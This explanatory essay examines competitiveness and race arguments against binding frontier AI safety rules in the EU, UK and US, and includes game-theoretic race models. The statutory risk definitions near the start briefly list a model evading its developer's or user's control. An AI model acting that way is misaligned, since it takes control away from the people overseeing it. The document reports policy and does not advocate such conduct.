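# Competitiveness and race arguments against binding frontier AI regulation

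## What are the competitiveness arguments, and what rules are they aimed at?

The competitiveness argument against AI regulation is that a country or state will lose companies, investment or its technical lead if it puts legally enforceable safety duties on its most advanced AI developers. This argument has become much more influential since 2023, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, openly favoured licences for powerful models and governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the change in US policy mainly to worry about overregulation and the wish to beat China.

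Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation. Because these models keep improving, lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and US states have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Their threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning.

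California, New York and Illinois all define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

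### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise by a company that no authority can enforce as such. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, for example, twenty leading AI companies made promises that included assessing the dangers of their models and publishing a framework for managing them. A signatory that breaks these promises risks little worse than a bad grade. CSIS cites an outside tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for compliance and the other leading developers a C or worse.

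A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce with fines, orders or court action. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Much of the required content overlaps with what companies promised in Seoul, but the state's Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework. The legislators' stated reason was that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislators adopted nearly the same finding.

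By that account, SB 53 requires little of a careful company and mainly constrains careless ones. Whether that is right depends on compliance cost, meaning the staff time, fees and delay that a rule adds to what the company would have done anyway.

The EU combines binding rules with a voluntary code. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (the Act's term for models that can do many tasks), and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe the Code as voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's duties.

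The US federal government has kept to voluntary measures. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, surveying the field in late November 2026, listed a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and noted that the bipartisan bills with mandatory duties had not yet become law.

### Four claims that evidence can test

People who make the competitiveness case often run several claims together. They need separating, because each could be true while the others are false.

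The relocation claim is that developers will move people, computing or headquarters to escape a rule. Moving only works if it puts the developer outside the rule's reach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company that closed its Manhattan office but kept its New York customers would still have all the same duties. This is a market-access rule, which applies to any company that does business in a territory, wherever it is based. A company can escape such a rule only by giving up the market. A developer that moved because of a rule and gained by it would be good evidence for the relocation claim. A threat to move is much weaker evidence, since companies have an obvious motive to make one.

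A different claim is that rules will slow American developers until China overtakes them. For that to happen, a rule has to take time or money away from frontier work, the loss has to be large compared with the lead (the time by which one country's best models are ahead of a rival's), and the rival has to avoid similar losses. A two-week delay would be alarming if the lead were one month but would hardly matter if it were a year.

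Opponents of binding regulation also cite Europe as a warning, claiming that heavy regulation of its digital economy led to fewer technology companies, less investment and later access to new products. It is easy to show that Europe trails the United States on some of these measures, but much harder to show that regulation is the cause, because Europe also has different capital markets, energy prices and languages. A fair test would compare firms that a rule affected with similar firms that it didn't affect, before and after it took effect. Even a clear result would apply to frontier AI only if the European rule resembled the one under debate.

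Finally, the patchwork claim is that conflicting state laws weaken a national industry, because a developer has to satisfy many legislatures while its foreign rivals satisfy one. This is the main argument for preemption, where federal law overrides state law. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considers cumbersome.

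It matters whether the laws conflict, because several laws that require the same document are much easier to comply with. Lawyers describe the same statutes differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the newest state act adds to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard.

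### Four meanings of competitiveness

The word "competitiveness" can refer to any of these:

- where developers are based
- how capable their models are against rivals' models
- how much investment and how many start-ups a place attracts
- how soon its people can use new models

A rule can harm one of these without affecting the others. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to run "know-your-customer" checks on the developers who train models there. If a state imposed that duty only on data centres inside its borders, some developers might rent computing in a neighbouring state. The first state would lose data centres, but the models would be just as good and its residents could use them as soon as everyone else.

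If a developer holds a model back from Europe for three months while its lawyers work through the AI Act, Europeans lose three months of access. But research in California continues at the same speed, and no one has relocated.

A paperwork duty on every firm that sells an AI product might take up a large part of a ten-person start-up's budget, while a frontier developer would barely notice it. A long mandatory test before each release would come closest to causing what people fear about China, because it would delay the models themselves. None of the three enacted state laws requires such a test. All three require a developer to publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" release, and no official has to approve the model. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership, addresses and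 contact people.

So evidence about one meaning of competitiveness often can't settle an argument about another. For example, weak start-up funding in Europe doesn't by itself show whether a reporting duty in California would help a Chinese laboratory catch up. Defenders of the competitiveness case reasonably reply that the four meanings are connected, because investment pays for computing, computing produces better models, and talent gathers where the best models are. I think this is plausible over a decade or so, but it's an extra claim that needs its own evidence.

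### The frontier rules on the books

The table below lists the main binding frontier safety rules in the EU and the United States as of early December 2026. It omits a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The state-law details come from the three statutes, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and from the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU details come from CSIS, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* and, for fines, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

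| Law | Applies from | Covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model duties | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | All providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties from 10^25 operations, or where the EU's AI Office designates a model | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Extra: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
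| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fullest duties where annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Framework and model reports as in California; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement every two years and share the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
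| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 (disclosure statement); January 1, 2028 (framework and audit) | Same thresholds | Framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers; file a yearly disclosure statement; hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The three state laws are similar, and all of them cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's law goes furthest because of its audit requirement. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers the company's conduct over a year, so it shouldn't delay any particular release.

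The fines differ much more than the duties do. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe the full state duties, though a company could commit several violations. The maximum European fine rises with turnover, so a provider with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million. If fines alone drove developers away, the effect should be easiest to see in Europe.

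The arguments have also been aimed at bills that never became law or became law in a weaker form. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which CSIS describes as going well beyond anything in the EU negotiations. New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 than the one now in law. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul's final text weakened the duties after pressure from the technology industry. Someone could have been right about SB 1047 and still be wrong about SB 53, so it helps to check which text a warning about "AI regulation" refers to.

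### A few companies, or thousands

The enacted frontier rules reach very few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS gets a smaller number using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. It listed around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, which would fall into the EU's upper tier.

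I wouldn't rely heavily on either count. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and Brookings also claimed that no existing model met the threshold, which Epoch's estimates contradict. But both counts are in single digits. The EU's lower tier is broader because it includes smaller model providers.

Much of the evidence in the debate comes from laws very different from frontier AI regulation. The EU's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. Colorado's 2024 AI law concerned businesses that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, state lawmakers passed a replacement bill that the law firm Baker McKenzie described as a sweeping rewrite.

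The AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It sets duties for model providers, and it also has a long set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These high-risk rules affect thousands of firms. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. The EU did not postpone the duties for frontier models. So a complaint about "the AI Act" could be about either set of rules, and a finding that paperwork hurt small software firms is weak evidence about the effect on a company with $500 million in revenue.

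One counterargument is that narrow rules may come to cover more companies. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations is fixed while training runs keep growing, and Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* already describes the companies under SB 53 as a "small but growing number". Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that even frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a report with each new model. Brookings adds that some venture capital investors expect indirect costs for the start-ups they fund.

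California's legislators also left open the possibility of regulating smaller companies, writing that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, so that the law continues to cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature will decide whether the law stays narrow.

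## How have governments used the arguments to keep rules voluntary?

### The European Union, late 2023

In November 2023, a few weeks before the EU agreed its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the planned duties for foundation models (then the usual name for general-purpose AI models) with self-regulation. The European Parliament had backed obligations for foundation model developers in June, and negotiators had made progress on a tiered system with stricter requirements for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described the three countries' move as a U-turn under pressure from domestic AI companies and thought it could jeopardise the whole Act.

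The three governments gave their reasons in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They accepted that AI systems needed comprehensive regulation. But they wanted European developers to emerge and "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI", and they warned against administrative burdens that "would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that he wanted rules for applications and not for the technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to the news site DailyAI.

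The governments called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was small, requiring each developer to make available a model card describing the model's capabilities, limits, intended use and security tests. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report each other's breaches. There would be no penalties at first, but sanctions might follow after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and didn't correct the problem.

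Two of the paper's reasons were unrelated to competition. The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology itself, and that rules for foundation models would be "un-tested norms".

The most detailed account of the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. The two start-ups that mattered most were Mistral AI in France, which was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees, and Aleph Alpha in Germany. About two months after its founding, Mistral was discussing generative AI with the head of the European Commission's digital department. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister, who also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the EU's AI Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

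Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder was a guest at a cabinet retreat. Google's chief executive met three European commissioners in a single day, and corporate interests accounted for 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023.

Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the negotiators deleted most of the binding obligations that Parliament had proposed, such as fundamental-rights checks. They kept transparency rules for all general-purpose models and added heavier duties for models above a training compute threshold, which only OpenAI's GPT-4 met at the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

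The competitiveness argument weakened the EU's rules for industry but did not make them voluntary, and the three governments lost on both of their main demands. They had explicitly opposed a two-tier approach, but the Act adopted one. They had also wanted no sanctions at the start, but the Act includes fines, which the Commission could not impose on model providers until August 2026. The code of conduct survived only as the Code of Practice, alongside binding duties.

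### The United Kingdom's postponed legislation

The United Kingdom started from the position that France, Germany and Italy wanted the EU to adopt. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how British ministers came to describe their approach as "pro-innovation" after Brexit. In 2021 the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, wrote that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". A strategy published later that year aimed to make the country "a global AI superpower".

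In a July 2022 policy paper, the government told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI" and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. It also proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself. A bank that used a model to assess loans would then answer to its usual regulators, while the model's developer would have no special duty.

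ChatGPT's release a few months later made that gap look more serious. In 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute to study the most capable models and hosted an AI safety summit, but it did not regulate companies' development of those models. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it. Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government had not yet kept this promise, and its September 2026 update on AI policy still listed no frontier AI bill.

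In September, officials acknowledged that the law might need to change. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson as saying that ministers should not assume existing law would "always be sufficient as AI capabilities develop". In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, said his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

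The government then went further than it had in its speeches. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This power would be binding, but a clause in a cybersecurity bill falls far short of the frontier AI law that Labour promised.

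On November 30, shortly after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, told a parliamentary committee that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". But the measures in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* were mostly requests. Burnham asked companies to be transparent, offered them independent evaluation by the renamed AI Security Institute, and sought an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

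British officials made the competitiveness argument most openly in 2021 and 2022, when they chose not to regulate. The argument is less visible in the later delay. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

Britain's weak leverage probably matters too. Ritchie and colleagues point out that it lacks both Washington's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Its voluntary testing arrangements also depend on the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had stopped testing bodies outside the United States from examining new frontier models, and that the British institute had only just resumed this work when Narayan spoke.

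### The United States, from a bridge to a policy

The first American commitments had a different justification. In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test the security of their systems internally and externally before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, and create a system to mark AI-generated content. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, pointed out that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

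Biden's officials talked about helping America "lead the way in responsible innovation", but they didn't claim that binding rules would make the country lose its lead. They promised an executive order and said they would pursue bipartisan legislation. When eight more companies made voluntary commitments in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called these commitments "an important bridge to government action". Biden later issued the executive order, but Congress did not pass the legislation.

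President Donald Trump's second administration made voluntary measures its policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that attacks the race argument, collects the key statements. Trump's Executive Order 14179, from January 2025, treated existing AI safeguards as a threat to "American technological leadership". In February, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. His speech combined the claim that rules hurt the industry with the claim that a weaker industry helps the country's enemies.

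The AI Action Plan of July 2025 applied these arguments to spending. It recommended that federal agencies limit AI funding to states whose rules might make the funding less effective. But it also said that preventing the misuse or theft of AI and watching for unforeseen risks "will require constant vigilance", and CSIS notes that several of its proposals, such as support for model evaluation, resemble goals in state bills. The plan accepted that the government should watch frontier models, and objected mainly to legal duties it considered onerous.

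This administration came closest to a mandatory check in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic gave restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, that would mean government clearance before release, a much stronger rule than any in the state laws.

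According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at the American firm Cravath, the White House nearly issued an order in May but withdrew it over concerns that it would be a "blocker" to innovation and competitiveness. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. In response to industry concerns, it gave the government 30 days instead of 90 to review models before release. Agencies would use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers could then choose whether to take part.

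Three months later, on September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google said they supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump rejected the idea the next day, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* in the Wall Street Journal (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, and he accused the people calling for guardrails of "bringing up things that won't happen".

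The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, signed by the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

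Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories left open the possibility of binding rules, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

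Promises like these can still have legal consequences. After the November midterm elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that their promises match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice suggests that lawyers see some risk in breaking a promise even where no AI statute applies.

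Trump hasn't softened his position since. On November 19, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation", Hürriyet Daily News reported in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In the same speech, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

### Did the argument cause these choices?

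Officials who cite competitiveness might mean it, but they might also be repeating what companies told them, hiding that they don't know how to write a good rule, or doubting that the risks are serious. These explanations can all be partly true, since a lobbyist may well persuade a minister who sincerely worries about China. But they lead to different expectations about when officials will change their minds.

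If lobbying drives policy, official positions should resemble companies' requests and change when those requests change. The resemblance is clear in Germany, where Aleph Alpha insisted in its lobbying papers on regulating applications and not models, and the government took the same position. Stanislas Polu, a French founder of the AI company Dust, boasted after a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next. In Washington, the 90-day review window shrank after industry complained.

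But governments had reached the same position without Aleph Alpha. More than a year before the German company's campaign, the British government decided to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. Abiri quotes US filings in which OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google described a "global AI competition". The companies submitted them in March 2025, two months after Trump signed Executive Order 14179, so they were agreeing with a position he had already adopted, although they may have lobbied his team earlier.

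September 2026 is a better test of whether Trump was simply doing what the leading laboratories wanted. The companies' public position changed while his stayed the same, which counts against that explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because supporting a coordinated slowdown is different from asking for a law with fines, and because the laboratories are not the only businesses with access to the White House. Nvidia sells chips to all of them, and its chief executive sat beside Trump when he announced the Accord.

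France, Germany and Italy opposed a two-tier system that would put the heaviest duties on the largest models. This is puzzling, though neither side usually mentions it, because in 2023 those duties would have fallen on an American company, and a government that wanted to help Mistral catch OpenAI should have welcomed that. Perhaps the three governments expected Mistral to cross the threshold soon, or sincerely believed that rules should never apply to models. Companies with American partners may also have shaped their view. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, and MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two were negotiating while Mistral campaigned for looser rules.

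That overlap is some evidence of Mistral's motives, since its lobbyists had stressed Europe's technological independence. It is much weaker evidence of the French government's motives, unless ministers knew about the talks. Cédric O's change of position calls for the same caution. As a minister in 2022 he said "we need more regulation" and accepted that Europe's rules might differ from America's, and a year later he was helping to organise the letter against the AI Act. By then he had changed employers, but ChatGPT had also come out and France had a promising developer of its own.

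Lack of expertise explains why governments kept rules voluntary in 2023 better than it explains why they still do in 2026. Nobody had enforced a law on foundation models when the three governments complained about untested norms, and Biden's officials presented voluntary promises as a stopgap while they prepared rules. If ignorance were the main obstacle, governments should have become more willing to legislate as they learned more. Britain has had a specialist institute since 2023, and the US government's testing centre has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Neither government has imposed a general duty on developers, although Britain's proposed inspection power would be a step towards one.

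Real doubt about the risks is easier to detect, because officials who doubt that AI is dangerous should change course when they see evidence of danger. To some extent they did, as when Mythos led a deregulatory White House to consider proof of safety before release. In Britain, The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects press commentary on Burnham's change of tone, including one writer's view that the change took the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning letter from the AI Security Institute. Trump's claim that the feared events won't happen is also about risk, separate from his beliefs about China.

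Doubt about the dangers can't fully explain Washington's position. By signing the Accord, Trump endorsed controls against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems in unintended ways, yet he still didn't want a law requiring them. The cost of the safeguards can't be the main reason either, since the companies had promised to adopt them regardless. That leaves the burdens of enforcement, which include legal liability, paperwork, and a text that is hard to amend when the technology changes. Those burdens are real, but much smaller than talk of killing an industry suggests.

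The administration's conduct in June 2026 is also hard to reconcile with a general fear of burdening American developers. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that kept model review voluntary, the government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models because it was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. About 100 approved American organisations regained access to one of the models two weeks later, and the government lifted the restrictions four days after that.

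This intervention burdened the company far more than a duty to publish a safety framework would have. A defender of the administration could fairly reply that it fits the race argument, because the aim was to keep a dangerous capability out of foreign hands. But on that reading, officials were weighing burdens against threats case by case, and they accepted a large burden on an American developer when they considered the threat serious enough.

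The history of Executive Order 14409 is the strongest evidence that the argument itself changed a decision. The same administration considered the same problem twice within weeks, and the concern about a "blocker" was raised between the two versions. But the argument came alongside lobbying, so their effects are hard to separate. Public accounts also don't establish that the May draft was mandatory, so the argument may only have shortened a review that was going to be voluntary anyway.

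Internal documents would reveal more about governments' motives than speeches can. Useful ones would include successive drafts with officials' comments, dated meeting records, and advice that civil servants gave before any company contacted them. The few that have become public don't fit any of the simple explanations well. In April 2023, Germany's economy ministry (BMWK) recommended in an internal memo "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage, a motive that involves neither competitiveness nor a favour to a company.

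Officials in Brussels, London and Washington heard much the same argument, but only the EU ended up with binding duties. The EU already had a bill far along in negotiation, and its Parliament wanted to keep rules for foundation models in it. In Britain and the United States, ministers and presidents could keep rules voluntary just by not proposing binding ones, so even a weak argument was enough.

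Washington's voluntary approach may soon change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of both parties already support bills that would make risk frameworks compulsory for frontier developers (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If one passes, Trump will have to sign it or explain a veto.

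## When would a safety rule cost a country its lead?

The officials who kept rules voluntary seldom explained how a safety rule would cost their country its lead. The usual reasoning is that safety work takes time, that whoever builds the most powerful AI first gains a large advantage, and that a rival who skips the safety work will get there sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of this view, describes the two priorities that follow from it. A country should avoid anything that slows its own frontier developers, including rules and voluntary limits, and it should try to slow its competitors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.)

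Simple mathematical models help to show when this reasoning holds.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote a model that later papers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ.
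- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers its score by one unit. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

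Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that number is above 1, the teams choose total safety.

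With two fully hostile teams (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams are half as hostile (e = 0.5), both choose total safety.

The risk of disaster rises if all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With e = 1, it chooses a safety level equal to its lead, so a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses 0.3. The runner-up could then overtake it only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain. In the example with two bitter rivals, making capabilities public raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

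Extra teams usually add danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

The model has no government, but it's easy to add one. Suppose a rule forces only the leading team, which has a lead of 0.3 and faces a 70% chance of disaster, to raise its safety level to 0.5. The runner-up can now win with any safety level below 0.2, and it will, because a bitter rival prefers even a small chance of success to watching the leader win. The leader loses its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to at least 80%.

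If the rule covers both teams, the runner-up can't set its safety below 0.5 either. The leader can then raise its safety to almost 0.8 and still win, which cuts the chance of disaster to about 20%. So the model supports the concern about a strict rule that binds only one side, and it gives people with that concern a strong reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

These results assume that safety always slows developers down, but a rule that made a company publish documents it had already written would hardly do so. They also assume that a bitter rival places no value on second place. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster harms every competitor equally. In a different race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers also spend more and move more slowly, but only the careless developer bears the risk. A careful country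 then has less to fear from a reckless rival, because an accident might stop the rival and leave everyone else unharmed.

### Two countries choosing whether to have a rule

In a smaller example, two countries each decide whether to have a safety rule. If both have one, each country's payoff is zero. If only one goes without, it gains g at the other's expense, through investment, customers or military strength. Each country without a rule also adds an expected accident loss of k to both countries, since a cyberattack or an engineered disease can cross borders.

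If the other country has a rule, dropping yours changes your result from 0 to g − k. If the other country has no rule, dropping yours changes your result from −g − k to −2k, which is also a change of g − k. So dropping your rule improves your result only if g is greater than k, whatever the other country does. If both countries drop their rules, the gains cancel out and each ends up with −2k, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both kept them.

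| | g = 10, k = 6 | g = 2, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries have a rule | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only country A goes without | A gets 4, B gets −16 | A gets −4, B gets −8 |
| Neither has a rule | −12 each | −12 each |

With g = 10, each country does better by dropping its rule, and both finish at −12. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A government in this position would lose by regulating alone, so "We can't regulate unless China does" is correct reasoning, and its best hope is an agreement that binds both sides. The same reasoning is mistaken with g = 2, because a country whose rival refuses to have a rule gets −8 if it keeps its own and −12 if it drops it.

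Here k is the accident loss that the rule would prevent, which could be tiny for a weak rule even if AI is very dangerous. People who defend a rule by saying it imposes almost no burden therefore also have to show that it achieves something.

A government that thinks k is close to zero doesn't need a race argument, since it has no reason to want the rule. President Trump made this simpler argument when he dismissed the feared dangers. The race argument matters for people who accept that a rule would prevent real harm but believe that g is larger. Nobody knows either number, so much of the disagreement comes from people's different guesses.

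The example also assumes that a second country without a rule adds as much danger as the first. If one such country were enough to cause the whole loss, then once one country raced, the other would gain by racing too, however large the loss, because its own restraint would not prevent any of it. But if the loss were larger than g, two countries that both started with rules would have no reason to abandon them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a more elaborate model, in which rivals race however large the shared catastrophe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

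### When a real rule would fit the theory

For a real safety rule to cost a country its lead, all of these have to be true:

- The rule slows developers materially, beyond what they would have done anyway.
- Rivals are close enough for the delay to let them catch up.
- Those rivals stay unregulated, or face much lighter rules.
- The rule binds by location, so a developer elsewhere can ignore it.

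The three American state laws probably cause little delay, since no official has to approve a release, though only measured costs can settle that.

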